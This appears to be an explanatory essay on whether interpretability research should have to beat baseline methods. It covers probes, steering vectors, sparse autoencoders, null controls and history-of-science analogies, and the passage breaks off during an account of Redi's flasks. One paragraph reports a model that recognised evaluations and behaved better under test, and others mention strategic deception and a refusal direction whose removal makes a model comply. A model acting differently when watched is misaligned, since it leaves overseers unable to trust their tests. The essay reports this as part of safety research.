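# Whether strict baseline requirements stifle exploratory interpretability research

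## Interpretability methods, baselines and the two kinds of claim

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why neural networks behave as they do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by correcting the network's errors over a large body of data. Programmers don't choose the weights, and they can't tell from looking at them why the finished network gives a particular answer. Interpretability researchers record what happens inside the network while it runs and look for patterns that people can understand.

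*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces interpretability work on language networks back to 2016. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, and his group at OpenAI set out to explain networks in terms of their weights. The field has since grown large, and its researchers disagree about standards. Some hold that a sound finding about the inside of a network is progress in itself. Others want early evidence that the finding helps someone do something better than simpler methods would.

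### Inside the network

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every layer of the network, it computes a list of numbers for each token. These numbers are its *activations*, and they change with each input, unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training. The standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and researchers still use for experiments, has twelve layers and computes 768 numbers per token at each layer. A twenty-token sentence therefore gives researchers more than 180,000 numbers to examine.

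Each position in such a list is a neuron. Many neurons respond to more than one thing, which makes them harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to images of cats and to images of cars. One explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (distinct properties of its input) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Geometrically, a list of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and a feature is a direction in that space. At most 768 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A network can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them.

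A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether BERT's activations separate favourable film reviews from hostile ones. She runs a thousand reviews through the network, saves the activations *h* for each, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for favourable reviews and negative for hostile ones. Then she tests the rule on reviews she held back. High accuracy means that a simple rule can extract the information from the activations, but a probe cannot show whether BERT uses that information.

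Researchers use probes to read a model's activations and *steering vectors* to change them. A steering vector is a direction that they add to or subtract from the activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour. One common way to compute a steering vector *v* is to take the average activation on text that has some property and subtract the average on text that lacks it. The researcher then replaces *h* with *h + αv*, where *α* sets the strength. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), describes an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

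Probes and steering vectors of this sort start from a concept that the researcher has already picked. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) starts without one. It is a second, smaller model that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a direction in the dictionary and each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present. For any one token, nearly all the *f*s are zero. Training penalises the SAE for rebuilding the activations badly and for using many features at once. For the word "bank" in a sentence about fishing, an SAE with 16,000 features might activate thirty, including one that is also active on "shore" and "estuary". A person or another language model labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. In October 2023, Anthropic's *Towards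 Monosemanticity* used an SAE to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Much of the field adopted the method, but its results on several tasks were disappointing when researchers tested it against methods that needed less compute.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. The standard example is a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". The model does this partly through attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Together, certain heads find a previous "A", identify the token that followed it, and raise the probability of that token coming next. The same mechanism would help a model that has read "Mrs Dalloway" complete a later "Mrs". Researchers test such explanations with *causal interventions*, in which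 they switch off or alter the heads and see whether the prediction changes as it should if the explanation is right. Even a confirmed explanation may be incomplete. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that these "induction heads" are only part of the path from input to output, and that the strictest definition of a mechanistic explanation would also require showing how the model recognises the repeating pattern in the first place.

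### What the word "baseline" covers

A baseline is a simpler or standard alternative with which researchers compare a method or result. Before the present dispute, critics had already objected that early probing work lacked baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, in badly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones.

Researchers use the word "baseline" for at least four comparisons. *Chance* is the score from guessing without looking at the input. A *null control* repeats the analysis where the claimed effect should be absent, such as in an untrained network. A *simpler explanation* is a more modest account of the same result, such as that a probe has picked up particular words and nothing more abstract. A *rival method* is another way of doing the same task. For language models, the usual ones are prompting (asking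 the model in plain words) and fine-tuning (training it further on examples).

A *strict baseline requirement* is the rule that interpretability work earns credit only if it beats rival methods on a task. The clearest written criterion of this kind comes from Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They complain that the field has been "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods only with each other, and their checklist for researchers asks whether a contribution outperforms prompting and fine-tuning. Their criterion is narrower than the strict rule because it applies to work that claims practical value, and they call exploratory work necessary to the field.

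### One probe and four comparisons

In an invented example, a team trains a probe on a language model's activations to detect complaints in customer messages. The team tests the probe on 1,000 new messages, 850 of which contain no complaint, and it labels 90% of the 1,000 correctly.

| Kind of baseline | What the team compares with the probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Answering "no complaint" every time | 85% |
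| Null control | The same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network | 88% |
| Simpler explanation | A rule that looks for words such as "refund" and "broken" | 90% |
| Rival method | Asking the model in a prompt whether the message contains a complaint | 93% |

The probe's 90% accuracy is less impressive against the 85% from always guessing "no complaint" than against the 50% from flipping a coin. Compared with always guessing "no complaint", the probe cuts errors by a third, from 15 to 10 per 100 messages. With 1,000 test messages, each score has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the five-point gap is unlikely to be luck. The team can conclude that the activations contain some information correlated with complaints, but not yet that the network learned that information.

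A probe on the untrained network's activations reaches 88%, even though that network has never learned anything about complaints. Its random weights still turn each word into a distinct pattern of numbers, and the probe can learn from labelled messages which patterns matter. Three of the five points above guessing therefore require no training of the network. The other two might reflect something the network learned, but on 1,000 messages a two-point difference could well be luck.

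A single untrained copy is also a weak baseline, because another set of random weights might have scored higher or lower. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test that accounts for this variation. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people, and a standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. In the test, the researcher runs the same analysis on *B* copies of the network with fresh random weights, counts how many score at least as well as the trained network, adds one, and divides by *B* + 1. The result is a p-value, an estimate of how often random weights alone would score at least as well. If the complaint team tried twenty copies and none reached 90%, the value would be 1/21, just under the customary threshold of 0.05. If two copies reached it, the value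 would be 3/21, or about 0.14, and the evidence that training made a difference would be weak.

The paper's own experiments show that the choice between chance and a null control can change the conclusion. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of trained BERT, with large effects, but at no layer did they differ significantly from probes on 100 randomly re-initialised copies. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat the random networks only at the middle layers. The paper adds that the other layers also contain grammatical information, much of which is already available from the representations of single words before any layer processes them. Comparison with random networks therefore tests whether a result depends on what the network learned, and a failure does not prove that the information is missing. Among other null controls, shuffling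 the labels checks whether the probe could have found a pattern in noise, and re-randomising one block of the network checks whether the result depends on that block.

A method that fails a null control may still be useful. Saliency maps mark which parts of an image mattered to a network's classification. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found that some of these maps looked just as convincing when the network's weights were random. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, cites this result in *Downstream Applications as Validation of Interpretability* (2025) as a warning against illusory insights. He also repeats a remark by Martin Wattenberg, a professor at Harvard, that some researchers had used saliency maps to notice that some of their images had labels written inside them. Marks had not checked the story. If it is true, a technique that fails as evidence about a network's computation still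 helped researchers find a fault in a dataset.

In the complaint example, the word-matching rule ties with the probe at 90%, so the score alone cannot show whether the probe detects complaints or just the vocabulary that usually comes with them. The tie does not prove that the probe detects only vocabulary, since the probe and the rule may be right about different messages. The team needs to test both on messages that use complaint words without complaining, such as "No refund needed, everything works", and on complaints that lack those words, such as "Third week without hot water. Wonderful." If the probe stays accurate on these messages and the rule does not, simple word-matching no longer explains the result.

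Marks ran into this problem with his own work. He and his colleagues had built SHIFT, a method for training a classifier to predict people's professions from their biographies without relying on gender. SHIFT finds internal units that seem related to gender and switches them off. It compared well with the only reasonable alternative the team could think of. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies worked about as well. He now worries that SHIFT amounts to "fancy token deletion", and says he will keep worrying until someone shows a task where deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds.

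Prompting is 93% accurate, three points better than the probe. A company that only wants its messages sorted should prompt the model, unless the probe has some other advantage, such as lower cost. But the result implies almost nothing about the inside of the network. The prompted answers come from the same network, so their accuracy is, if anything, a reason to think the network contains information about complaints. It is no reason to doubt what the probe found in the layer it was trained on.

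The result of a comparison also depends on what resources the baselines may use. Marks asks for a "fair fight", in which the baselines have the same resources as the interpretability method. The complaint probe was trained on labelled messages, so a fair comparison would put some of those messages into the prompt as worked examples, and would include a model fine-tuned on them. In the tougher comparison that he calls "no holds barred", researchers may also collect new data for the baselines.

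Under a strict baseline requirement, the complaint probe gets no credit because it scored 90% and a baseline scored 93%. The same requirement can also pass a result that deserves suspicion. Suppose that prompting and the word-matching rule had each scored 86%, and a probe on the untrained network had scored 90%. The complaint probe would pass because it beat the first two, but its score would give no sign that the network had learned anything about complaints.

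### Descriptive findings and tool claims

The example mixes two things that a researcher might want to assert. A *descriptive finding* is a claim about what a network contains or does inside. A *tool claim* is a claim that a method helps someone achieve a goal better than the available alternatives. Both can concern one and the same SAE feature:

- Descriptive finding: "This feature is active when the model's reply flatters the user, and almost never otherwise."
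- Tool claim: "Turning this feature down reduces flattery more than an instruction not to flatter does, and leaves the model's other abilities intact."

Either sentence can be true while the other is false. A plain instruction might remove more flattery than any change to the feature, and the description would still be correct. Conversely, the feature might track exclamation marks and warm adjectives in any kind of text, so the description would be wrong, even if turning the feature down still made replies less flattering than the instruction did. Researchers at Anthropic treat the step from a feature's meaning to its effect as a separate research problem. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) offer preliminary work on using features' connections to later parts of the network to predict which ones will steer a model's behaviour.

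The two sentences call for different comparisons. The description needs checks that the pattern is real, that it depends on what the network learned, and that no more mundane explanation accounts for it. It doesn't need a comparison with a rival method such as prompting, because an instruction in a prompt doesn't explain when the feature is active. The tool claim is itself a comparison with rival methods, so supporting it requires testing against them.

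Several authors make a similar distinction in different terms. Orgad and colleagues separate "insights", the findings that interpretability work produces, from "actions", the decisions that people would not have made without those findings. Nanda and colleagues distinguish contributions to understanding from contributions to methodology. They call comparison with baselines crucial for methodology. For understanding, they mainly ask researchers to derive non-trivial predictions from their interpretation and test them, provided that the interpretation matters for safety. One paper can make both kinds of contribution. They say that their own study of how language models recognise known and unknown entities mattered more as evidence that SAEs are good for making discoveries than for what it revealed about the models' false statements.

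Marks adds that a *downstream task* is one whose goal a person can state without mentioning interpretability. "Make the model more honest" qualifies, but "find the circuit for this behaviour" does not, because only an interpretability method could succeed at it, so no other kind of method can serve as a baseline.

### The dispute and its parties

Researchers disagree about which interpretability work should have to outperform other methods, and how early. On one side, Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, written at Anthropic, defend observational results as a central part of a young science. David Bau of Northeastern University replied to the DeepMind team at a workshop in December 2025 and published his reply as *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* maintains the goal of understanding networks completely, and *The Pragmatic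 Interpretability Trap* objects that judging interpretability against methods that never look inside the model favors whatever beats those methods, whether or not it produces understanding. On the other side, Nanda's team wants researchers to ground their projects in *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals nobody can yet test directly. Marks wants more researchers to show that their insights solve some problem, even a toy one, that other methods cannot. Orgad and colleagues want the field to make practical use a core criterion for judging its work.

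The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Nanda's team thinks that some fraction of the field should pursue curiosity-driven science, Marks addresses "more (not all)" interpretability researchers, and Orgad and colleagues accept exploratory papers that propose no action. On the other side, Olah and Jermyn warn that a striking pattern counts for little until researchers have ruled out other sources for it, and their example is the same family of saliency maps that worries Marks. Bau and Nanda both co-wrote Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which has some thirty authors. Advocates of null controls also concede that these controls have limits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework, on the grounds that such work exists to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

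## The argument for observing networks before demanding task results

Most scientists train in mature fields, where people already agree on what to measure and how. Olah and Jermyn warn that the habits of such fields can mislead researchers in interpretability. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. Young sciences tend to begin with qualitative results and become quantitative as they mature.
2. Interpretability is a young science. It has no established paradigm, and even its basic units are in dispute.
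3. A single number can help researchers choose between hypotheses they already have, but it is a poor source of new ones.
4. Researchers can measure a metric with great rigour and still go wrong, because the metric may not track the property they care about.

They conclude that the field should treat qualitative results as "first class citizens". Other defenders of exploratory work, David Bau among them, add a fifth premise:

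5. Nobody can say in advance what the most important discoveries will be good for.

Olah and Jermyn criticize summary statistics, single numbers that stand in for a large body of data. Their argument applies to baselines because comparing methods usually produces summary statistics, such as 90% for a probe and 93% for a prompt. If the field gave credit only for beating other methods, it would depend on the kind of evidence Olah and Jermyn trust least at this stage.

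### How young sciences begin

One of the essay's examples is the discovery of spectral lines, the narrow bands of colour in the light that a heated element gives off. Olah and Jermyn call this discovery a qualitative result and say the subject only really became quantitative when Niels Bohr connected the lines to the orbits of electrons.

The history is less tidy than that. Anders Ångström had measured the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible lines precisely by the 1860s, and in 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula that fitted four of them:

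λ = 364.6 × *n*² / (*n*² − 4) nanometres, for *n* = 3, 4, 5 and 6

With *n* = 3, Balmer's formula gives 656 nanometres, the wavelength of hydrogen's red line. Balmer could not explain why the formula worked. Bohr's model of the atom explained it almost thirty years later, in 1913. Chemists had also found a use for spectral lines long before Bohr, and Robert Bunsen and Gustav Kirchhoff used them to discover the element caesium in 1860.

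The example therefore supports a weaker premise than the essay's. Researchers in young sciences record patterns they cannot yet explain, and some of these prove valuable, but the records can be quantitative from early on. Olah and Jermyn would probably accept this, since they say that the line between the two kinds of research is blurry and that each can help the other. Spectroscopy suggests that a critic in 1885 would have been wrong to dismiss Balmer's formula because it solved no practical problem, but it gives interpretability researchers no reason to put off measurement.

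### Whether the field has a paradigm

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the shared concepts, methods and standards that define a legitimate contribution to a field. Once a field has a paradigm, its researchers solve puzzles with agreed tools until unsolved anomalies accumulate and cause a crisis. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is still pre-paradigmatic. Their evidence is that researchers still argue about whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of features.

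Lee Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, disagrees. He argues that the field inherited almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition that models the mind with networks of simple units. The idea that networks represent things comes from there, as does the idea that one representation can be spread across many neurons. He finds precedents for the methods too:

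| Interpretability | Precedent in neuroscience |
|---|---|
| Collecting the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly | Hubel and Wiesel's work of 1959 on what individual neurons respond to |
| Switching off a component to see what changes | Burning or cooling part of a brain |
| Sparse autoencoders | Olshausen and Field's sparse coding (1996) |
| A "Donald Trump neuron" in an artificial network (2021) | A "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in a human brain (2005) |

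Sharkey distinguishes two waves of interpretability research. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, some people in deep learning doubted that networks contained any interesting structure, so finding and documenting some was a contribution in itself. He thinks researchers won that argument. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things then caused a crisis, which researchers eased from 2022 with the theory of superposition and with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). By 2025 he saw a second crisis. Small SAEs miss features, while larger ones split them into pieces. Attempts to use SAE features on downstream tasks have had mixed results, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of "feature".

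Sharkey thus accepts the fact on which Olah and Jermyn base their case, but disputes what to call it. He also says that the answer is partly subjective. He grants that one could validly call interpretability pre-paradigmatic if it is a branch of machine learning rather than of neuroscience, because it has had to struggle for acceptance in machine learning. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) says that this struggle continues, and describes responses to the field's work that range from scepticism to dismissal. Replying to *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Adam Shai asked whether having a poor paradigm rather than none makes any difference to what researchers should do.

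Sharkey's history has some bearing on the dispute about baselines. If it is right, one more demonstration that networks contain interpretable structure is worth less now than in 2015, because fewer people doubt it. The methods the field inherited also have known faults. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* describes a thought experiment in which researchers apply the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, a device that engineers understand completely. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording carried it out on a simulated chip in 2017. They disabled transistors one at a time and checked which of three video games would still start. Some transistors were essential to only one game, but finding a "Donkey Kong transistor" explains nothing about how the chip runs Donkey Kong. Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake when they switch off parts of a network, and the youth of their field does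 not excuse it.

The case for observation is not much stronger if interpretability is pre-paradigmatic. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* points out that Kuhn thought pre-paradigmatic research amounts to gathering facts, mostly at random. In that case, interpretability researchers have to explore, but they should also expect much of what they collect to be unimportant.

### What a single number leaves out

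Olah and Jermyn use Anscombe's quartet to show that summary statistics can hide large differences between datasets. The quartet is four datasets of eleven points each, published by the statistician Francis Anscombe in 1973. In all four, the average of *x* is 9, the average of *y* is 7.5, the correlation is 0.82 and the best-fitting straight line is *y* = 3 + 0.5*x*. On a graph they look nothing alike. The first is a loose band of points around the line, and the second is a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie exactly on a different line and one lies far above it. In the fourth, ten points form a vertical column and the eleventh lies far to the right.

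Researchers in mature fields can accept losing this much detail when they have few hypotheses to choose between. Physicists testing general relativity against a particular rival theory of gravity can measure a quantity for which the two theories predict different values. Interpretability researchers often have no such list of hypotheses. Olah and Jermyn compare them to a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy, who would have missed the right answer because nobody knew about nuclear physics. More precise measurements of the Sun's output could have helped him rule out burning coal, but they would not have led him to nuclear fusion.

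The essay gives two reasons why researchers rely on summary statistics anyway. Researchers in almost every field can read a line plot, whereas a richer display of a network's contents usually needs custom software. Standard formats are also easy to defend, because work that uses them will at least be recognised as science.

However, researchers can get hypotheses from numbers, and the essay itself contains an example. When researchers plot neural networks' performance against their size on logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line. Olah and Jermyn say that such a regular pattern must mean something.

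*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes another case, a project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin that Nanda's team supervised. They wanted to know what a language model learns when developers train it to reason at length. For each token of the reasoning model's output, they calculated how far its predictions differed from those of the base model, the version before that training. The large differences clustered at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracked. When they had the base model continue from "Wait", it also backtracked fairly well. They concluded that the base model might already be able to backtrack but not to determine when it should. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model occasionally triggered backtracking. The hybrid recovered a substantial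 part of the reasoning model's performance.

An average over all the tokens would have hidden this pattern. The researchers found it because they had a separate number for each token and could read the sentence around it. Olah and Jermyn's premise holds in a narrower form. Researchers miss hypotheses when they collapse their data into one figure, such as a score against prompting, but measurements that keep the detail avoid this problem.

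### Metrics that mislead

Some interpretability papers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to an interesting property, and measure it over many runs with error bars. Olah and Jermyn call this a kind of "cargo-cult science", Richard Feynman's term for work that has the outward form of science without the substance. The error bars show how precisely the researchers measured the metric, but not whether it tracks the property.

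Anthropic's researchers made a mistake of this sort. The usual penalty on an SAE for using many features is the sum of the active features' strengths, *f*₁ + *f*₂ + …, so a feature with a strength of 6 adds twice as much to the penalty as one with a strength of 3, although each is only one feature. Tanh-regularization replaces *f* with tanh(*f*), which rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so both features add almost exactly 1 and the penalty comes closer to counting features. The summary statistics for this method looked promising at first, but when the researchers later inspected the features themselves, they found that the statistics were misleading.

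In this case inspection revealed an error that the metrics had not, but a better test might have revealed it too. Nanda's team also distrusts the usual SAE metrics, and questions what a lower but still non-zero approximation error means. It recommends that researchers adopt a proxy task only if success at it would convince them that they had made progress towards their real goal.

Researchers can design better tests without comparing their method with others. Nanda's team gives the example of the claim that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If the claim is true, removing that direction should make the model comply, which researchers can check. Distrust of bad metrics is not a reason to reject experiments like this.

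Proxy tasks can mislead people like any other metric, as Nanda's team says. A lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark full of them and fail on strategic deception. Researchers who replace approximation error with a task must therefore check that the task tracks what matters. That check is usually easier for a task, because people who know nothing about SAEs can still look at the lies a detector missed. It is much harder to judge from an approximation error how much of the network someone has understood.

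### The signal of structure

Researchers who rely on observation need a way to tell a discovery from an accident. Olah and Jermyn propose the *signal of structure*, meaning structure in the observations that "cannot be an artifact of measurement or have come from another source". A researcher who notices an unexpected pattern asks whether it could have come from noise, her instrument, or another source, such as the input to the network. If she can exclude all of these, she may conclude that the pattern reflects something in the network, even if she doesn't know what.

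A pattern can decisively rule out noise. In an invented example, a researcher plots 100 of a network's weights on a grid and finds that the positive ones form a perfect ring, with negative ones everywhere else. If each sign were a coin flip, the probability of this arrangement would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. She had not predicted a ring, and a cross or a spiral would have impressed her just as much. But even if there were a million equally striking arrangements, and she had looked at 1,000 grids and shown only the best, the probability would still be only about 1 in 10²¹. By contrast, 1,000 statistical tests on pure noise, at the customary threshold of 0.05, would produce about fifty "significant" results.

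Olah and Jermyn say that the most striking observations remain notable even when researchers have cherry-picked them. They argue that the cells Robert Hooke saw under his microscope were obviously real, whatever else he had looked at and left out. They describe the signal of structure as an informal counterpart to statistical significance. A significance test starts from a particular hypothesis, whereas here the researcher starts from a pattern that nobody predicted.

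The ring rules out chance, but other sources are harder to exclude because a network's architecture and inputs have structure of their own. A result can therefore be overwhelming evidence against noise without being evidence about what the network learned. Olah and Jermyn warn that some saliency maps look highly structured mostly because the original image is. Similarly, the sentiment probes in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* beat chance but did no better than probes on randomized copies of BERT.

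One of the essay's positive examples is DeepDream, a technique Google researchers published in 2015. It alters a picture step by step to strengthen whatever a layer of an image network already responds to, until animals and eyes appear in photographs of clouds. Olah and Jermyn argue that this structure could only have come from inside the network. They are probably right, and a researcher can check by running the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network to see whether the animals disappear, which would show that they depended on training.

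Olah and Jermyn admit it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. Their test works best for glaring patterns, and they believe interpretability still has a great many of these to find. Much everyday work in the field deals with fainter ones. Suppose a researcher labels an SAE feature "flattery" after reading the twenty texts that activate it most strongly. The label may be right, but a reader looking for a theme in twenty texts can often find one. Such a label does not pass the test by itself, so the researcher has to check it on texts she did not use to choose it.

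### Discoveries that nobody planned

Bau's argument in *In Defense of Curiosity* begins with Venetian glass. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were selling spectacles, a trade Bau calls "pragmatic glassmaking". In 1608 Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch spectacle-maker, applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo built his own the following year, improved its magnification from three times to twenty, and showed Venetian senators ships that were fifty miles away. The Senate doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter.

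Bau thinks AI has put people in a similar position. For the first time they have a second example of intelligence, and they can take this one apart. He wants researchers to use it to study what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if nothing practical depends on the answers. But he thinks the field's most important work is research that increases human understanding, for instance by teaching people things that AI systems have learned and no human knew.

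A reader named Davi objected that Galileo had not been idly curious. He had been working on the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited a paragraph to add background, including Copernicus's proposal that the Earth moves around the Sun. The corrected story supports curiosity guided by an important question. Other people could also test Galileo's telescope. The ships he showed the senators became visible to the naked eye hours later, so the senators could confirm that the telescope worked on ships before anyone had to trust it on Jupiter. Interpretability researchers can similarly test a new method on a network whose workings they already know.

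Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, makes a more general argument in a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and then doing so before they had invented the theory. Nanda's team wants researchers to explain how their work will help AI development go well, and to prefer work that becomes useful within about ten years. Ngo expects this kind of reasoning to steer people away from important science, which he thinks often comes from open-ended curiosity.

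His examples show that a demand for foreseeable uses could have stopped great work, but a funder could not use them to recognise such work beforehand. Newton also spent years trying to date biblical events and the reigns of ancient kings. He could not have predicted the uses of his mechanics or his chronology, and only the mechanics turned out to matter. Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but replies that the hard part is identifying the great ideas. It also expects that the field already has too much curiosity-driven work, because many researchers enjoy it most.

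Time also matters, because some applications of basic research come centuries later. Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, and engineers put the first satellite into orbit 270 years after that. Nanda's team thinks there is a real chance of human-level AI within two to five years, and especially values research that would be useful by then. Someone who expects to have several decades can wait much longer for results.

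In the same discussion, Ngo says he wants approaches that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and he names interpretability as one of roughly two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. That is a reason to fund interpretability, but it comes from his judgement about which questions are deep. The unpredictability of breakthroughs alone would be an equally good reason to fund any other field that looks unpromising.

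A project by a team at Anthropic led by Jack Lindsey provides more direct evidence that exploration can work without a task to guide it. The project began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they noticed that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to correspond to being the Assistant. They then had practical questions to test, such as whether holding a model at a high value along that direction would make it harder to trick into breaking its rules. Nanda's team, which tells this story, thinks the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had begun by looking for proxy tasks.

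Nanda's team attributes Lindsey's success partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new frontier models, which few others have studied and where much remains to be found. It advises most other researchers to set time limits on their exploration. Early access is a more useful guide for funders than the example of Newton, because they can at least check in advance whether a group will be among the first to study something.

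### What the argument excuses

Even in their weaker forms, the premises justify excusing a descriptive finding from rival-method baselines. A researcher might report that certain neurons in a language model track whether a quotation is still open. Her report can be accurate even if a few lines of ordinary code find missing quotation marks better. If she had to beat that code first, she would also start at a disadvantage. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model and are then compared with methods that don't require it.

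Even on the same premises, she still needs null controls. She can compare the neurons with those of an untrained network without a settled paradigm or a list of competing theories, because there is always one alternative to test, that the pattern has nothing to do with what the network learned. She doesn't necessarily need a metric either, since she can plot the activations of both networks side by side and look at them. Nobody can foresee the uses of a discovery, but that is no reason to leave open whether it is real. Olah and Jermyn's own test already requires such checks, because a pattern passes only after the researcher has considered every other source and any "less interesting explanation". For these neurons, one such explanation is that they simply respond to quotation marks and stay active for the next few words, which she can test with longer quotations.

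## How early biology worked and how far the comparison holds

Olah and Jermyn's main example of a qualitative discovery is the cell, which Robert Hooke described in *Micrographia* (1665). They say the discovery took many decades to lead to quantitative tools such as white blood cell counts. Early microscopists left enough records to check whether they looked first and measured later.

### Hooke's cork

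In *Micrographia*, Hooke describes cutting a smooth face on a piece of cork with a sharpened penknife. He thought he could see pores under the microscope but wasn't sure, so he shaved off a very thin slice, laid it on a black plate because cork is pale, and focused light on it with a lens. He could then plainly see something like a honeycomb, made up of "little Boxes" that he called cells.

The discovery of the cell was quantitative from its first publication. Robert Hooke counted about 60 cells in an eighteenth of an inch of cork, or 1,080 to the inch, and calculated that a cubic inch would hold 1,259,712,000. The last digits of that figure are meaningless because his initial count was rough.

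Hooke also used the cells to explain three known properties of cork. It is light because it is mostly air, it floats and seals bottles because neither water nor more air can get into the closed cells, and it springs back after squeezing because the trapped air expands again. He then found a similar texture in the pith of elder and the stalks of fennel and carrots. He searched these plants for valves like those in veins, but reported that he could not say anything definite about them.

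Hooke mistakenly thought cork was a kind of mushroom growing on the tree, and he did not know that the boxes he saw in it had anything to do with the basic units of life. Olah and Jermyn are right that he could establish a structure without understanding it. But he also measured it, tested it against known facts and reported a search that failed, all within a few pages.

### The Royal Society and the little animals

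Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a draper in Delft, made microscopes with a single tiny lens. In 1674 he wrote to the Royal Society in London that he had seen minute animals in lake water. Lane (2015) reports in *The unseen world* that the Society's secretary, Henry Oldenburg, had published almost all of Leeuwenhoek's letters until then, but published only three of the next twelve, none of which mentioned the animals.

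Leeuwenhoek defended his observations in a long letter of October 1676. He had caught rain in a new porcelain dish and found nothing alive in it. When water evaporated from his samples, he topped them up with melted snow, the purest water he could get. He compared water from his well, the sea and the rain, and checked it day after day, often for a week before anything appeared. Lane argues that details that sound naive, such as the new dish, were precautions against contamination.

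Other people still could not see the animals. The astronomer Christiaan Huygens tried to repeat some of Leeuwenhoek's observations, failed, and suspected "illusions of his sight". Leeuwenhoek refused to explain his methods and sent testimonies from eight respectable men instead. The botanist Nehemiah Grew tried to repeat the observations for the Society and also failed, so the Society turned to Hooke.

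*Hooke's Three Tries*, from Lens on Leeuwenhoek, reproduces the minutes of the meetings. On 1 November 1677, Hooke examined ordinary pump-water and found nothing. A week later he used a better microscope and rainwater in which pepper had stood for two or three days, as in one of Leeuwenhoek's experiments, and again found nothing. On 15 November the pepper had stood for nine or ten days, and nine named witnesses, including Grew and the architect Christopher Wren, saw great numbers of tiny animals swimming. Hooke had wondered whether his microscope was too weak, whether November was the wrong season, or whether such creatures did better in Holland, but he thought it most likely that they had not yet had time to develop.

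After seeing the animals, the members asked for trials with rainwater alone and with other seeds, to test whether the pepper mattered. Hooke's handwritten minutes, transcribed in Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Robert Hooke finally succeeded in replicating Leeuwenhoek's observations of little animals*, record a debate about where the animals came from. Hooke thought they hatched from eggs in the air or on the pepper, while Wren thought they arose without parents. Wren still proposed baking the pepper to destroy any eggs, a test that could have counted against his own view.

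### Redi's flasks

Nine years earlier, Francesco Redi, a physician at the Medici court in Florence, had published an experiment of this kind on larger creatures. Most people believed that rotting meat produced worms by itself. Linda Hall Library's *Francesco Redi* (2019) describes how he put snake, fish, eel and veal in two sets of flasks, sealing one set and leaving the other open. Worms appeared only in the open flasks. Redi concluded that the worms came from eggs laid by flies.

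Redi's sealed flasks kept out air as well as flies, so they would also have stayed free of maggots if meat produced maggots but needed air to do so. Redi therefore covered a container with mesh that let in air but kept out flies. As Penn State's *Spontaneous Generation* reports, no maggots appeared on the meat, although some appeared on the mesh.

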